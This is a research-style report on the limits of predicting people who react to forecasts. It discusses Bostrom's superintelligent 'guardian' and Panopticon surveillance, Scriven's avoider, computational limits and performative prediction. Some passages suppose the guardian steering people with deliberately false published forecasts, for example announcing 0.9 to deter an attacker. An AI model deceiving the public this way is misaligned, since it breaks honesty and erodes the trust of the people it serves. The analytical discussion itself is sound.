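# Limits on predicting people who respond to forecasts and countermeasures

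## The question and the terms it needs

Unlike the weather, people can learn of a forecast about them and change what they do. Logicians, game theorists, psychologists and historians have studied how this limits prediction. These limits also matter in the debate over artificial intelligence, where some people hope that a superintelligence could protect humanity from every other catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. But people cause some catastrophes deliberately, and those people would know about the superintelligence and want it to fail.

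In this report, *guardian* means a hypothetical superintelligence of this kind whose job is to protect humanity from catastrophes and which is *aligned*, meaning that it has the goals people meant it to have. Its good will and intelligence are therefore assumed. The open question is how well they would let it predict people who learn of its forecasts, study its sensors, randomize their choices or come up with something new.

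### The claim and its critics

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out which policies lead to which results. It could help to "reduce or eliminate other existential risks", that is, threats to the long-term survival of intelligent life on Earth. His example was a danger that people would cause, the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that comes first may remove the danger from nanotechnology. He therefore favoured building one, with great care, as soon as possible.

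This argument has a gap, because a guardian could foresee things better than people do and still not foresee them well enough to justify the word "eliminate". A modern meteorologist forecasts far better than any sailor of 1800 but still cannot tell you the weather on a given day next spring. Bostrom's guardian also has resources other than foresight. He expected a superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, and he thought it could persuade its opponents to behave differently or block them. A guardian that had disarmed everybody would have much less to predict, so its success would be evidence of its power but only weak evidence of how well it could predict.

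Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* is mostly about the danger from superintelligence itself. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the book's argument, whose central thesis is that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default result of an intelligence explosion. The argument also includes a principle of technology policy, which is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". An aligned superintelligence would be an obvious technology to speed up if it could provide the protection described in the 2003 essay.

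The physicist Max Tegmark described guardians more concretely in his book *Life 3.0*, which sets out twelve possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In the "protector god" scenario, an essentially omniscient and omnipotent AI looks after human happiness, intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control, and hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. The "gatekeeper" interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building a second superintelligence. It has to recognise only one kind of project, whereas the protector god has to anticipate everything that might hurt people. By calling the protector god omniscient, Tegmark assumes that it can make such predictions, which is the point in question.

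A broad form of the claim seems to be common. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says that many people who expect superintelligence believe the outcome depends entirely on alignment. In their view, if alignment fails, humanity permanently loses power, and if it succeeds, people use the AI to solve all their other problems. The paper argues against this view and calls for preparing for a wider range of challenges.

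Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest account of what a guardian would have to watch. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless societies acquire unusual powers of policing and global governance. By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. For example, he imagines a world where nuclear bombs could be made from only glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use such a bomb whatever the consequences for themselves, and he thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million.

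Bostrom counters them with a thought experiment, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether anyone should build the system. He also concedes that monitoring citizens helps much less when the danger comes from states.

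Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, argued for decades against managers and social scientists that no expertise can make human affairs fully predictable. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces how his argument changed. It begins with the claim that a marriage or a political party consists partly of the beliefs of the people in it, while an atom or an amino acid doesn't depend on what anyone believes. When a well-known survey found that Italians took less pride in their government's actions than the British did, MacIntyre replied that "pride" was a different thing in the two countries, since many Italians would have said that their honour depended heavily on the chastity of their female relatives. He reasoned that if the units of study change from one society to the next, nobody can build general causal laws out of them, and that without such laws social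 science will never have the predictive power of physics.

This counts against a science of universal laws, but a guardian might not need one. It could learn what pride means in Naples and in Leeds separately, and it would need only probabilities. MacIntyre himself later conceded that the behaviorism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which explained conduct without using beliefs as causes, could not be refuted by analyzing concepts alone. Researchers had to pursue it as far as they could and see whether it succeeded by its own standards. He thought it had not. But if such theories have to be tested this way, the limits of predicting people are largely a matter for evidence.

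### Four tasks

Arguments about guardians often run together four tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

A *forecast* is a probability given in advance to a stated event, such as a 2 percent chance that somebody releases an engineered virus within ten years. Such a forecast may help a government set its budget, but it doesn't identify anyone for the police to investigate. A *warning* is a forecast specific enough in actor, method, place or time to act on, such as a high probability that a particular group will release a virus from a particular building this month. *Detection* means observing preparations already under way, as when a supplier notices a strange order or a camera records someone assembling a device. Some defenses need no forecast because they work regardless of who attacks or when. Bostrom's examples include better air filtration and stronger public health systems, which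 would limit an epidemic from any source.

The Panopticon works by detection. It has to notice, for example, that someone is building a bomb and interrupt them, which does not require predicting months earlier who would build one. Much of the scheme would therefore still work even if people were proven unpredictable. Bostrom says its success depends on how long the destructive act takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. He thinks that a state making full use of present technology could already handle a considerable part of the range of threats from individuals or small groups.

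MacIntyre's argument has the most force when guilty preparations must be told from innocent ones. One of his examples, in Blakely's account, is an office worker who throws a surprise party for a colleague. He may do it out of gratitude, or out of resentment, because he believes that the colleague hates surprises. A camera would record the same scene either way. Much of a bioterrorist's laboratory work likewise looks like a vaccine researcher's, so a guardian that sees every movement still has to infer the purpose.

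Defense without a forecast avoids that problem but has others. Bostrom notes that restricting materials fails once the ingredients are everywhere, as glass and batteries are, and that there may be no adequate protective technology for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones. Deterrence does not stop people who accept being caught. How much a guardian needs to predict depends on how well detection and defense work, which will vary from one danger to another.

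### Storms and burglars

The guardian can predict natural catastrophes more easily than human-caused ones because nature doesn't respond to forecasts. A hurricane follows the winds and warm water whether or not anyone has published its track. Better satellites and faster computers therefore improve the forecast, with no reaction from the storm to offset the gain. Likewise, a civilization that can calculate an asteroid's path and push it aside need not worry that the asteroid will change course in response. Bostrom thinks technology is plausibly a greater source of risk than nature, although he is less sure of this for devastation than for extinction.

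Suppose a burglar has the police patrol schedule. If a car will pass the house at two o'clock, he comes at three. If the police predict that he will come at three and move the car, he reads the new schedule and comes at two. More computing power helps the police only if they keep its results from him or stop relying on a fixed plan. A person who can find out exactly what a predictor expects can always do something else, which is called diagonalization. The police can choose patrol times at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, and the burglar can choose his times the same way. He may also read the schedule and stay at home. That would make a forecast of a burglary wrong but leave the street safe, so a guardian can be useful without being accurate.

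Besides reading the schedule, the burglar can conceal what he is doing and invent new methods. He can wear a courier's jacket and carry his tools in a parcel, and he will conceal himself better if he knows where the cameras are. If he finds a way to open a lock that everyone believes is secure, the police have no earlier cases from which to estimate the danger, and their cameras may show nothing that anyone recognises as a break-in.

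People react to forecasts, conceal what they do and invent new methods, and these three difficulties recur in every kind of evidence on the subject. Reaction mostly undermines forecasts and warnings, while concealment undermines detection. Invention can undermine all of these, as well as defenses designed around known methods. It can also happen quickly. Bostrom imagines a laboratory that publishes a paper one week and a blogger who explains the next week how anybody could use the result for mass destruction, which in a bad case would leave hours or days to respond. More computing power might help with one of the three difficulties and not another, so each has to be considered separately.

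### Judging a forecaster

Judging how good a forecaster is requires three more terms. The *base rate* is how common an event or a type of person is before anyone considers specific evidence. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20 percent, the event happens about a fifth of the time. The *Brier score*, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference, across all forecasts, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

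Suppose a burglar strikes a street on two nights out of ten, so the base rate is 20 percent. One forecaster says "20 percent" every night. Her squared gap is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on each burglary night and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on each of the other eight, for an average of 0.16. Her colleague says "50 percent" on four nights, which include both burglaries, and "0 percent" on the other six. His squared gap is 0.25 on each of the four nights and 0 on the other six, for an average of 0.10. Ten nights are too few to judge a forecaster, but the arithmetic would be the same for ten thousand. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the colleague's forecasts would help the police decide which nights to patrol, and his lower score reflects that.

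A good Brier score can be misleading when events are rare, as are the events that a guardian exists to prevent. Suppose we use Bostrom's figure of one person in a million who would cause mass destruction if it became easy. A forecaster who gave everybody a probability of zero would earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.000001 but would identify none of these people.

Screening for dangerous people is difficult because their base rate is so low. A country of 100 million people would contain about 100 of them. A method that flagged 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would pick out 99 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a real threat. Bostrom suggests that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter.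 To reach even that ratio, the method could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 10,000, instead of one in 100. It would still miss one of the 100 dangerous people, and in the worst cases Bostrom considers, one person is enough to cause a catastrophe.

This report covers the evidence on whether a guardian could do better, starting with mathematical proofs and game theory, then laboratory experiments and forecasting tests, and then the historical record. The historical record includes terrorism, state weapons programs, concealment from known sensors, and inventions, including those that several people made independently at about the same time.

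## Proofs that an agent can defy a prediction of itself

If certain human choices were provably unpredictable in principle, no amount of intelligence would let a guardian foresee them. The philosopher Michael Scriven believed he had such a proof, which he published in 1964 as "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior". Philosophers debated it into the 1970s and took it up again from 2010. His argument requires the person avoiding prediction to be able to repeat the predictor's calculation, which someone facing a superintelligence probably could not do.

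### Scriven's avoider

The argument has two parties, a predictor and an avoider. Suppose that the avoider is a smuggler who can take the north road or the south road, and that the predictor tries to work out which. In the restatement by Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The smuggler has a free choice. He is free only in the ordinary sense, which leaves open whether the laws of physics settle what he will do.
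2. His dominant motive is to make any prediction of his choice fail. He will take the worse road if that does it.
3. He learns the prediction before he sets out. Somebody may tell him, or he may work it out himself, if he has the same data as the predictor, knows the same laws and can repeat its calculation without mistakes.
4. He takes the other road, so the prediction is false.

People who first hear this often reply that the predictor should foresee the reversal and switch its answer. But the smuggler defies whichever answer the predictor finally settles on, however many times it has switched along the way. Better knowledge of smugglers doesn't help either, since he uses the same knowledge to reach the same answer. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict such a choice even in principle. His argument does not rely on chance in physics, and the avoider could equally be a robot. (Scriven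 also considered an avoider who lets a random device choose for him, but this makes him only as unpredictable as the device.)

Alan Turing had used the same trick to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always got this right. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D itself. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "loops", D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor facing a machine that falsifies its predictions is in a structurally similar position.

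Philosophers disagree about how much the likeness explains. Victor Gijsbers argues that Turing's result underlies every such case. Rummens (2022) replied in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that some clear examples involve nothing undecidable, which seems right. If a box lights its green lamp whenever somebody enters "red", an onlooker who sees the entry can tell at once which lamp will light. Turing's proof also sets no time limit, so D can always run H to the end, but the smuggler has to leave by morning.

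Karl Popper reached a related conclusion in 1950, when he asked whether a machine could predict its own future states. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, he derived the answer "no" from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. He then extended this to the prediction of others. Once a person finds out about the predictor, his behaviour depends partly on the predictor's behaviour, and the predictor can no longer forecast him without forecasting itself. (Popper's better-known argument, that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, concerns inventions and is a separate one.)

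### The premise Scriven did not state

Scriven's argument works only if the predictor has perfect knowledge, makes no errors and has enough computing power to finish its calculation. Otherwise, a better predictor might have succeeded where this one failed. The avoider must meet the same three conditions to repeat the calculation. Scriven stated the conditions on the avoider but not those on the predictor, and Lewis and Richardson argued that he had therefore overlooked the possibility that the two sets conflict.

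Even if the predictor and the avoider both have perfect knowledge and calculate without error, they may not both be able to finish, because the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. In the simplest case, the predictor has to imitate all of the avoider's deliberation, which takes more operations than the avoider uses, and the avoider has to repeat everything the predictor does, which takes more operations than the predictor uses. They can't each use more operations than the other, so at least one of them can't finish. Scriven tacitly assumed that there is some amount of calculation for each side that lets both finish, which Lewis and Richardson named the Compatibility Premise.

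Lewis and Richardson drew two diagrams, each with the amount of calculation available to the avoider on the horizontal axis and the amount available to the predictor on the vertical axis. One region marks where the predictor can finish its calculation, and another marks where the avoider can. In the first diagram, the premise that both can finish is true. The regions overlap in the upper right, where both sides have plenty of computing power, and Scriven's avoider defies the prediction there. In the second diagram, the regions never meet, however much computing power both sides have. Where only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction, so the prediction succeeds. Where the predictor does not finish, it has no valid prediction and can only guess. Lewis and Richardson compared this with countries that arm against each other. The number of weapons each country considers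 enough depends on how many the other has, and there may be no pair of arsenals that satisfies both.

They found no reason to accept the premise, and they thought that its leading to Scriven's conclusion was a convincing reason to reject it. This may look like begging the question, but there is a stronger version of the argument. In a deterministic world, if the predictor completes a faultless calculation from complete data, its answer is right. If the avoider also finishes, he defies the answer, which makes it wrong. The answer cannot be both right and wrong, so the predictor and the avoider cannot both finish, whatever amounts they are given.

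Scriven tried to show that there is some possible avoider whom no possible predictor can predict. This is easy to confuse with a weaker claim, which Lewis and Richardson accepted, that for every possible predictor there is some possible avoider it cannot predict. The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one, just as every number having a larger one does not imply that some number is larger than all the others. An avoider with more computing power can defeat a given predictor, but a still more powerful predictor can then predict that avoider.

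Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit, who postpones his choice until he has finished calculating, however long that takes. He would defeat every predictor, but if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either finished calculating, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson did not accept as possible even in principle.

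### A predictor with ten times the computing power

Suppose a guardian spends 10²¹ operations working out which road the smuggler will take. The smuggler, using his brain and a large computer, can do 10²⁰ operations before he has to leave. If he tries to repeat the guardian's calculation, he will get only a tenth of the way through. He then has no prediction to defy, so he has to choose in some other way, perhaps from habit or on a hunch. If the guardian needs fewer than ten of its own operations to imitate one of his, it can simulate his whole deliberation, including the failed attempt, and see which road he takes.

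If the guardian imitates the smuggler faithfully, no shortcut can give him the guardian's answer with less work than the guardian does. Suppose he had one that fitted into his 10²⁰ operations. He would use it to get the answer and then take the other road. But the guardian, running through the same deliberation, would have predicted that other road, so the shortcut would have given him the wrong answer.

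This reasoning is close to the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. They showed that a computer allowed enough extra steps can solve some problems that it could not solve without them. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, adapted their proof to decisions. Imagine a table with a row for every possible decision-maker and a column for every yes-or-no question. Each cell holds the answer that the decision-maker gives within T steps, and silence counts as "no". Suppose that some method could fill in any cell within T steps. Somebody could then build a decision-maker that takes question *k*, uses the method to find the answer in row *k* and column *k*, and gives the opposite answer. This decision-maker also finishes within T steps, so it has its own row, say row 500. On question 500 it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.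 Any general method for predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves.

Lloyd's theorem rules out a fast method that works for every possible decision-maker, but many particular decisions are easy to predict. If a man has ordered the same breakfast for thirty years, his waiter can predict tomorrow's order with almost no effort. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Lloyd's conclusion that anybody who wants to predict our decisions has to do, on average, at least as much calculation as we do. Even where there is no shortcut, the theorem limits only the number of steps, so a machine that executes steps a thousand times faster than a brain can do all of the brain's work and still finish first. Lloyd described a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and arrives at its decision before the brain does.

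The theorem suggests that a ten-to-one advantage may be too small for the guardian. In their original proof, Hartmanis and Stearns used about T² steps to predict what happens within T steps, which would mean 10⁴⁰ steps to predict the smuggler's 10²⁰. A year later Stearns and F. C. Hennie found a general method that multiplies T only by roughly its logarithm, a factor of about 66 for 10²⁰ steps. A guardian with a ten-to-one advantage would therefore need a fairly efficient imitation of the smuggler, while one with a million-to-one advantage could use an inefficient one.

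The guardian could have far more computing power than unaided people, so Scriven's argument gives them little protection. The argument still applies to an opponent with comparable machines, such as a hostile government that runs its own superintelligence. Computing power also doesn't determine what happens when the guardian discloses its prediction, reveals it by acting on it, or doesn't know the person's present state.

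### When the prediction reaches the avoider

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, analysed the case in which the predictor has to reveal its answer. She imagines a box that flashes red when someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, and green when someone enters the prediction that it will flash red. Such a box is easy to build, or to simulate in a few lines of code. Even a predictor with unlimited time, computing power and information about the past fails if it must enter its prediction into the box, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does, and the box always does the opposite.

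The difficulty disappears if the predictor keeps its answer to itself. The box then responds to somebody else's entry, and an observer who knows that entry can forecast the light perfectly. Rummens describes an intermediate case, in which the predictor has a correct prediction in its memory but cannot reveal it without making it false. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle shows only that one cannot predict a system while acting on it in a way that makes the prediction false. This seems right as a point about physics, but the restriction is serious for a guardian, which exists to act on the people it predicts.

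A guardian might have to disclose its predictions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, a court could demand the grounds for an arrest, or a parliament could ask to see the forecasts behind a policy. Publishing a forecast to a whole population raises further problems, because people react in many different ways. A smuggler who always did the opposite of what he heard would be easy to steer, since the guardian could announce "south" whenever it wanted him to go north. But the announcement would be a lie, and a smuggler who suspected this would probably stop reacting so regularly.

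Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a secret forecast is useful only if the guardian acts on it. Suppose the guardian predicts that the smuggler will go south and sends a patrol to the south road. The smuggler hears about the patrol from a friend and goes north, without having done any of the 10²¹ operations. Rummens argues more generally that a predictor that uses its knowledge secretly still interacts with the person, who may discover the prediction through that interaction.

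The guardian faces Popper's difficulty because it has to forecast what the smuggler will do given the patrol it is about to send, and which patrol it should send depends on that forecast. More computing power helps it search for a response that works even if the smuggler notices, such as patrolling both roads or arresting him at home before he can choose one. Whether there is such a response that people would accept depends on the situation, and a faster computer won't change that.

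### Two predictors that each try to infer the other

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert asked what any predictor could know about a universe that contains it. He defined an *inference device* as anything with a setup, which typically fixes the question, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". A device infers a fact about the world if, for each value the fact could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer on whether the fact has that value. The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction.

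Every such device fails on some question. The simplest is whether its answer will be "no", because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. Adding helpers doesn't remove the limit, because the device and its helpers form a larger device, which fails on another question of the same kind.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the result for two devices and illustrates it with Bob and Alice. Early one morning, somebody asks Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at eleven o'clock, and asks Alice whether Bob will *not* be thinking "yes" then. Each must be thinking of his or her answer at eleven. If Bob's answer is "yes" and he is correct, Alice's answer is "yes". If she is also correct, Bob is not thinking "yes", which contradicts his answer. If Bob's answer is "no" and he is correct, Alice's answer is "no". If she is also correct,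 Bob is thinking "yes", which again contradicts his answer. So at least one of them must be wrong, however much they can calculate and whatever the laws of physics are.

The theorem assumes that every setup of one device is compatible with every setup of the other. If this fails, one device partly controls which questions the other can be set up to answer. In any group of devices that meet the condition, at most one can infer all the others. The theorem allows a guardian to be that one, and a guardian could also avoid this limit by restricting its rivals' choices. But two independent superintelligences could not both be sure of inferring each other.

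The result rules out only guaranteed correctness on every question about the other device. A predictor that is right 99 times out of 100 on ordinary questions would not violate it. Wolpert also notes that the limit on a single device applies even when the device answers after the event, so the theorems are more about answers that refer to themselves than about the difficulty of predicting the future.

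### The cost of simulating everyone

The smuggler's guardian had enough computing power to imitate one person, but a guardian of humanity might have to consider eight billion. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating what a computer needs to match the brain, measured in floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, per second (FLOP/s). In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he wrote it for, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. One of his methods, based on the signals between neurons, gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ each, eight billion people would need 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

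The research organisation Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work, so by Carlsmith's estimate one chip matches about one brain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million. *Largest AI Data Center*, apparently a later analysis by the same organisation, gives 20.2 million for the end of March 2026, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. That could simulate about one person in 400 continuously, or everybody for three and a half minutes a day. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled in 2025. The table shows how long the world would need to close the gap if the total kept tripling every year, which is far from certain.

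| FLOP/s per brain | FLOP/s for 8 billion people | Multiple of the March 2026 total | Years of tripling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | about 4 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | about 400 | 5.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | about 40,000 | 9.6 |

Electricity would be a problem too. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, those 15 million need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. At the same efficiency, eight billion H100 equivalents would need about a thousand times the city's power, although later chips will presumably use less power per operation.

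These figures could be far too low, because reproducing the decisions of one particular brain is harder than performing tasks as well as a brain. If it required simulating molecules, it would be out of reach, since Syrakos notes that simulating a single protein for a few microseconds can take days on powerful computers. The figures could also be too high, because a guardian, like the waiter, may not need to simulate a brain to predict what somebody will do. It might simulate only dangerous people, but it would first have to find them, and they are very rare.

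### Why speed does not supply the missing data

Before it can simulate the smuggler, the guardian needs to know the state of his brain and what will happen to him before he leaves. Ismael argues that no part of the universe can ever have all the information that fixes the future. To be certain of what happens here tomorrow, a predictor would need to know today's conditions everywhere within a light-day, some 26 billion kilometres, and light from most of that region has not yet arrived. This limits certainty but matters little in practice. Dorst points out that some events can be predicted from imprecise data. If a box turns on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, the predictor needs to know only roughly where the lever is.

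People are harder to predict than the box because small differences inside them can change what they do. Syrakos mentions the weather, where small errors in the starting data grow until forecasts become useless after about two weeks. Nobody knows how fast such errors grow in a simulated person, and the rate probably depends on the decision. A smuggler who has always taken the north road may be predictable for months, while a phone call could sway one who is undecided. The guardian would also have to simulate the caller to foresee the call.

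Suppose the guardian has the smuggler's phone records, purchases and movements but cannot see into his brain. Many different versions of him fit these records. The guardian can simulate a random sample of them and count how many take the south road. If 3 percent of all the versions would, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of a million cuts the error to about 0.02 points. More computing power lets the guardian estimate this share more precisely, but learning whether the real smuggler is among the 3 percent requires new observations of him.

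Better instruments, which a superintelligence might invent, could supply some of these. There may also be a limit that no instrument can remove. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses one possibility, Knightian freedom, which is a kind of physical unpredictability for which even probabilities are not available. If human choices had this property, the guardian could not be sure even of the 3 percent.

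## What happens when a forecast is published

Even with plenty of data and computing power, a guardian would have to consider what people do once they read its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that if a respected source published an economic forecast widely, people would act on it and change the economy the forecast described. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible.

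Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can board a ship for the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, has seen him leave and follows in a special train. Holmes gets off early, at Canterbury, and Moriarty's train rushes past towards Dover. But if Moriarty had expected this, he would have stopped at Canterbury, and if Holmes had expected that, he would have stayed on until Dover. Each man can keep correcting his forecast of the other forever, because whichever stations they choose, one of them would have done better to choose differently.

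### Forecasts that stay correct

In 1954 three economists asked whether a public forecast could still be right after people had reacted to it, and showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied a commodity whose price depends on the price that suppliers expect, and so on any forecast they believe. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may win votes for the leading candidate or for the one who is behind.

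The effect of publishing a forecast depends on the *reaction function*, which gives the true probability of an event after a particular forecast of it is published. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is a *fixed point* of this function. A forecast that becomes false because people learn of it is *self-defeating*.

Suppose a guardian publishes a probability *p* that somebody will attack a port this month. If it publishes zero, the port takes no precautions and the true probability is 0.4. The port hires more guards as the forecast rises, and each 10-point increase in the forecast lowers the true probability by 3 points. The reaction function is therefore 0.4 − 0.3*p*. A forecast of 0.4 would be wrong once published, because the extra guards would bring the true probability down to 0.28. To find a forecast that stays accurate after publication, the guardian solves *p*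 = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4 / 1.3, or about 0.31. If it publishes 0.31, the port hires enough guards to bring the true probability to about 0.31.

Simon showed that a forecast that stays correct after publication exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the true probability up the side, the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where the two are equal. The reaction function runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it starts or ends in one of the diagonal's corners, that corner is a fixed point. Otherwise it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross the diagonal, and the crossing is a fixed point. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once.

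The proof doesn't show where the fixed point is. A forecaster that doesn't know the reaction function can publish a forecast, see the resulting true probability, publish that, and so on. The table shows this procedure for the port and for a second port that reacts more strongly, with a reaction function of 0.9 − 1.5*p* and a minimum of zero. The second port's fixed point is 0.36.

| Round | Forecast for the first port | Forecast for the second port |
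|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

At the first port, each error is 30 percent of the one before, so the forecasts settle. At the second port, each error is one and a half times the one before, until the forecast swings between 0 and 0.90 forever. A forecaster that knew the second port's reaction function could easily calculate 0.36 and publish it at once, but it would need observations of how people react to learn that function. The table also assumes that the forecaster sees the true probability after every round. In practice, it would see only whether an attack happened, and it would need many similar months to tell 0.28 from 0.40.

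Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must also know how much people believe the forecast. If the first port gives the forecast only half as much weight, its reaction function is 0.4 − 0.15*p*, and the guardian's forecast of 0.31 is about four percentage points too low. Each forecast would also affect how much the port trusts the next one, so the reaction function would keep changing. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

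Some reactions push the event towards the forecast. Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" for people who do the same. Drivers who avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Suppose all depositors withdraw their money when the published chance of a run is 50 percent or more, and leave it otherwise. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are then both correct, so the forecaster decides whether the bank fails. A warning that one country is about to attack another could work the same way if it persuaded the second country to strike first. A guardian that wanted only to be correct would have no reason to prefer the peaceful forecast.

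### An attacker who strikes when nobody expects it

Suppose one attacker reads the forecast for the port and strikes only when it is below 0.5, because a higher figure means guards will be waiting. A forecast below 0.5 makes the attack certain, so it should have been 1, and a forecast of 0.5 or above prevents the attack, so it should have been 0. In Simon's square, the reaction function runs along the top edge to the middle and then drops to the bottom edge, crossing the diagonal without touching it. No correct forecast exists, so no computer can find one. Like the smuggler who always does the opposite of what he hears, this attacker is easy to steer, and a false forecast of 0.9 keeps the port safe for as long as he believes it.

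Elections and markets rarely jump like this because people differ. Each voter changes his mind at a different point, so the total changes almost smoothly. It still moves in whole votes, but with millions of voters each step is too small to matter, whereas a single attacker's decision changes in one large step.

The guardian's ignorance can also smooth the curve. Suppose it knows only that the attacker's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If it publishes 0.5, there is an even chance that the threshold is higher and he strikes, so 0.5 is a correct forecast given what the guardian knows. The correct forecast is still 0.5 if the guardian learns that the threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51, but no forecast is correct once it learns the exact threshold. Better information about the attacker therefore never gives the guardian a more informative forecast to publish, although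 it does show which figure would deter him.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought this problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. In their framework a forecaster uses a model, such as one that estimates each borrower's risk of default, and people's behaviour depends on which model is used. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better predict the behaviour that it causes. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each model is tested on the behaviour it would itself cause.

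*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that sends everybody leaving a concert down the same country road, which then jams. A forecaster can check whether a model is stable using only the data the model has produced. But to find the optimal model, the forecaster has to know how people would react to models it has never used. For a guardian, that could mean knowing how people would react to warnings of war it has never issued.

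The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak and smooth enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. When the forecast is a single number and the measure is squared error, a one-point change in the forecast must shift the outcome by less than one point. The first port meets this condition and the second does not. The paper also included a case much like the attacker with a threshold, in which retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

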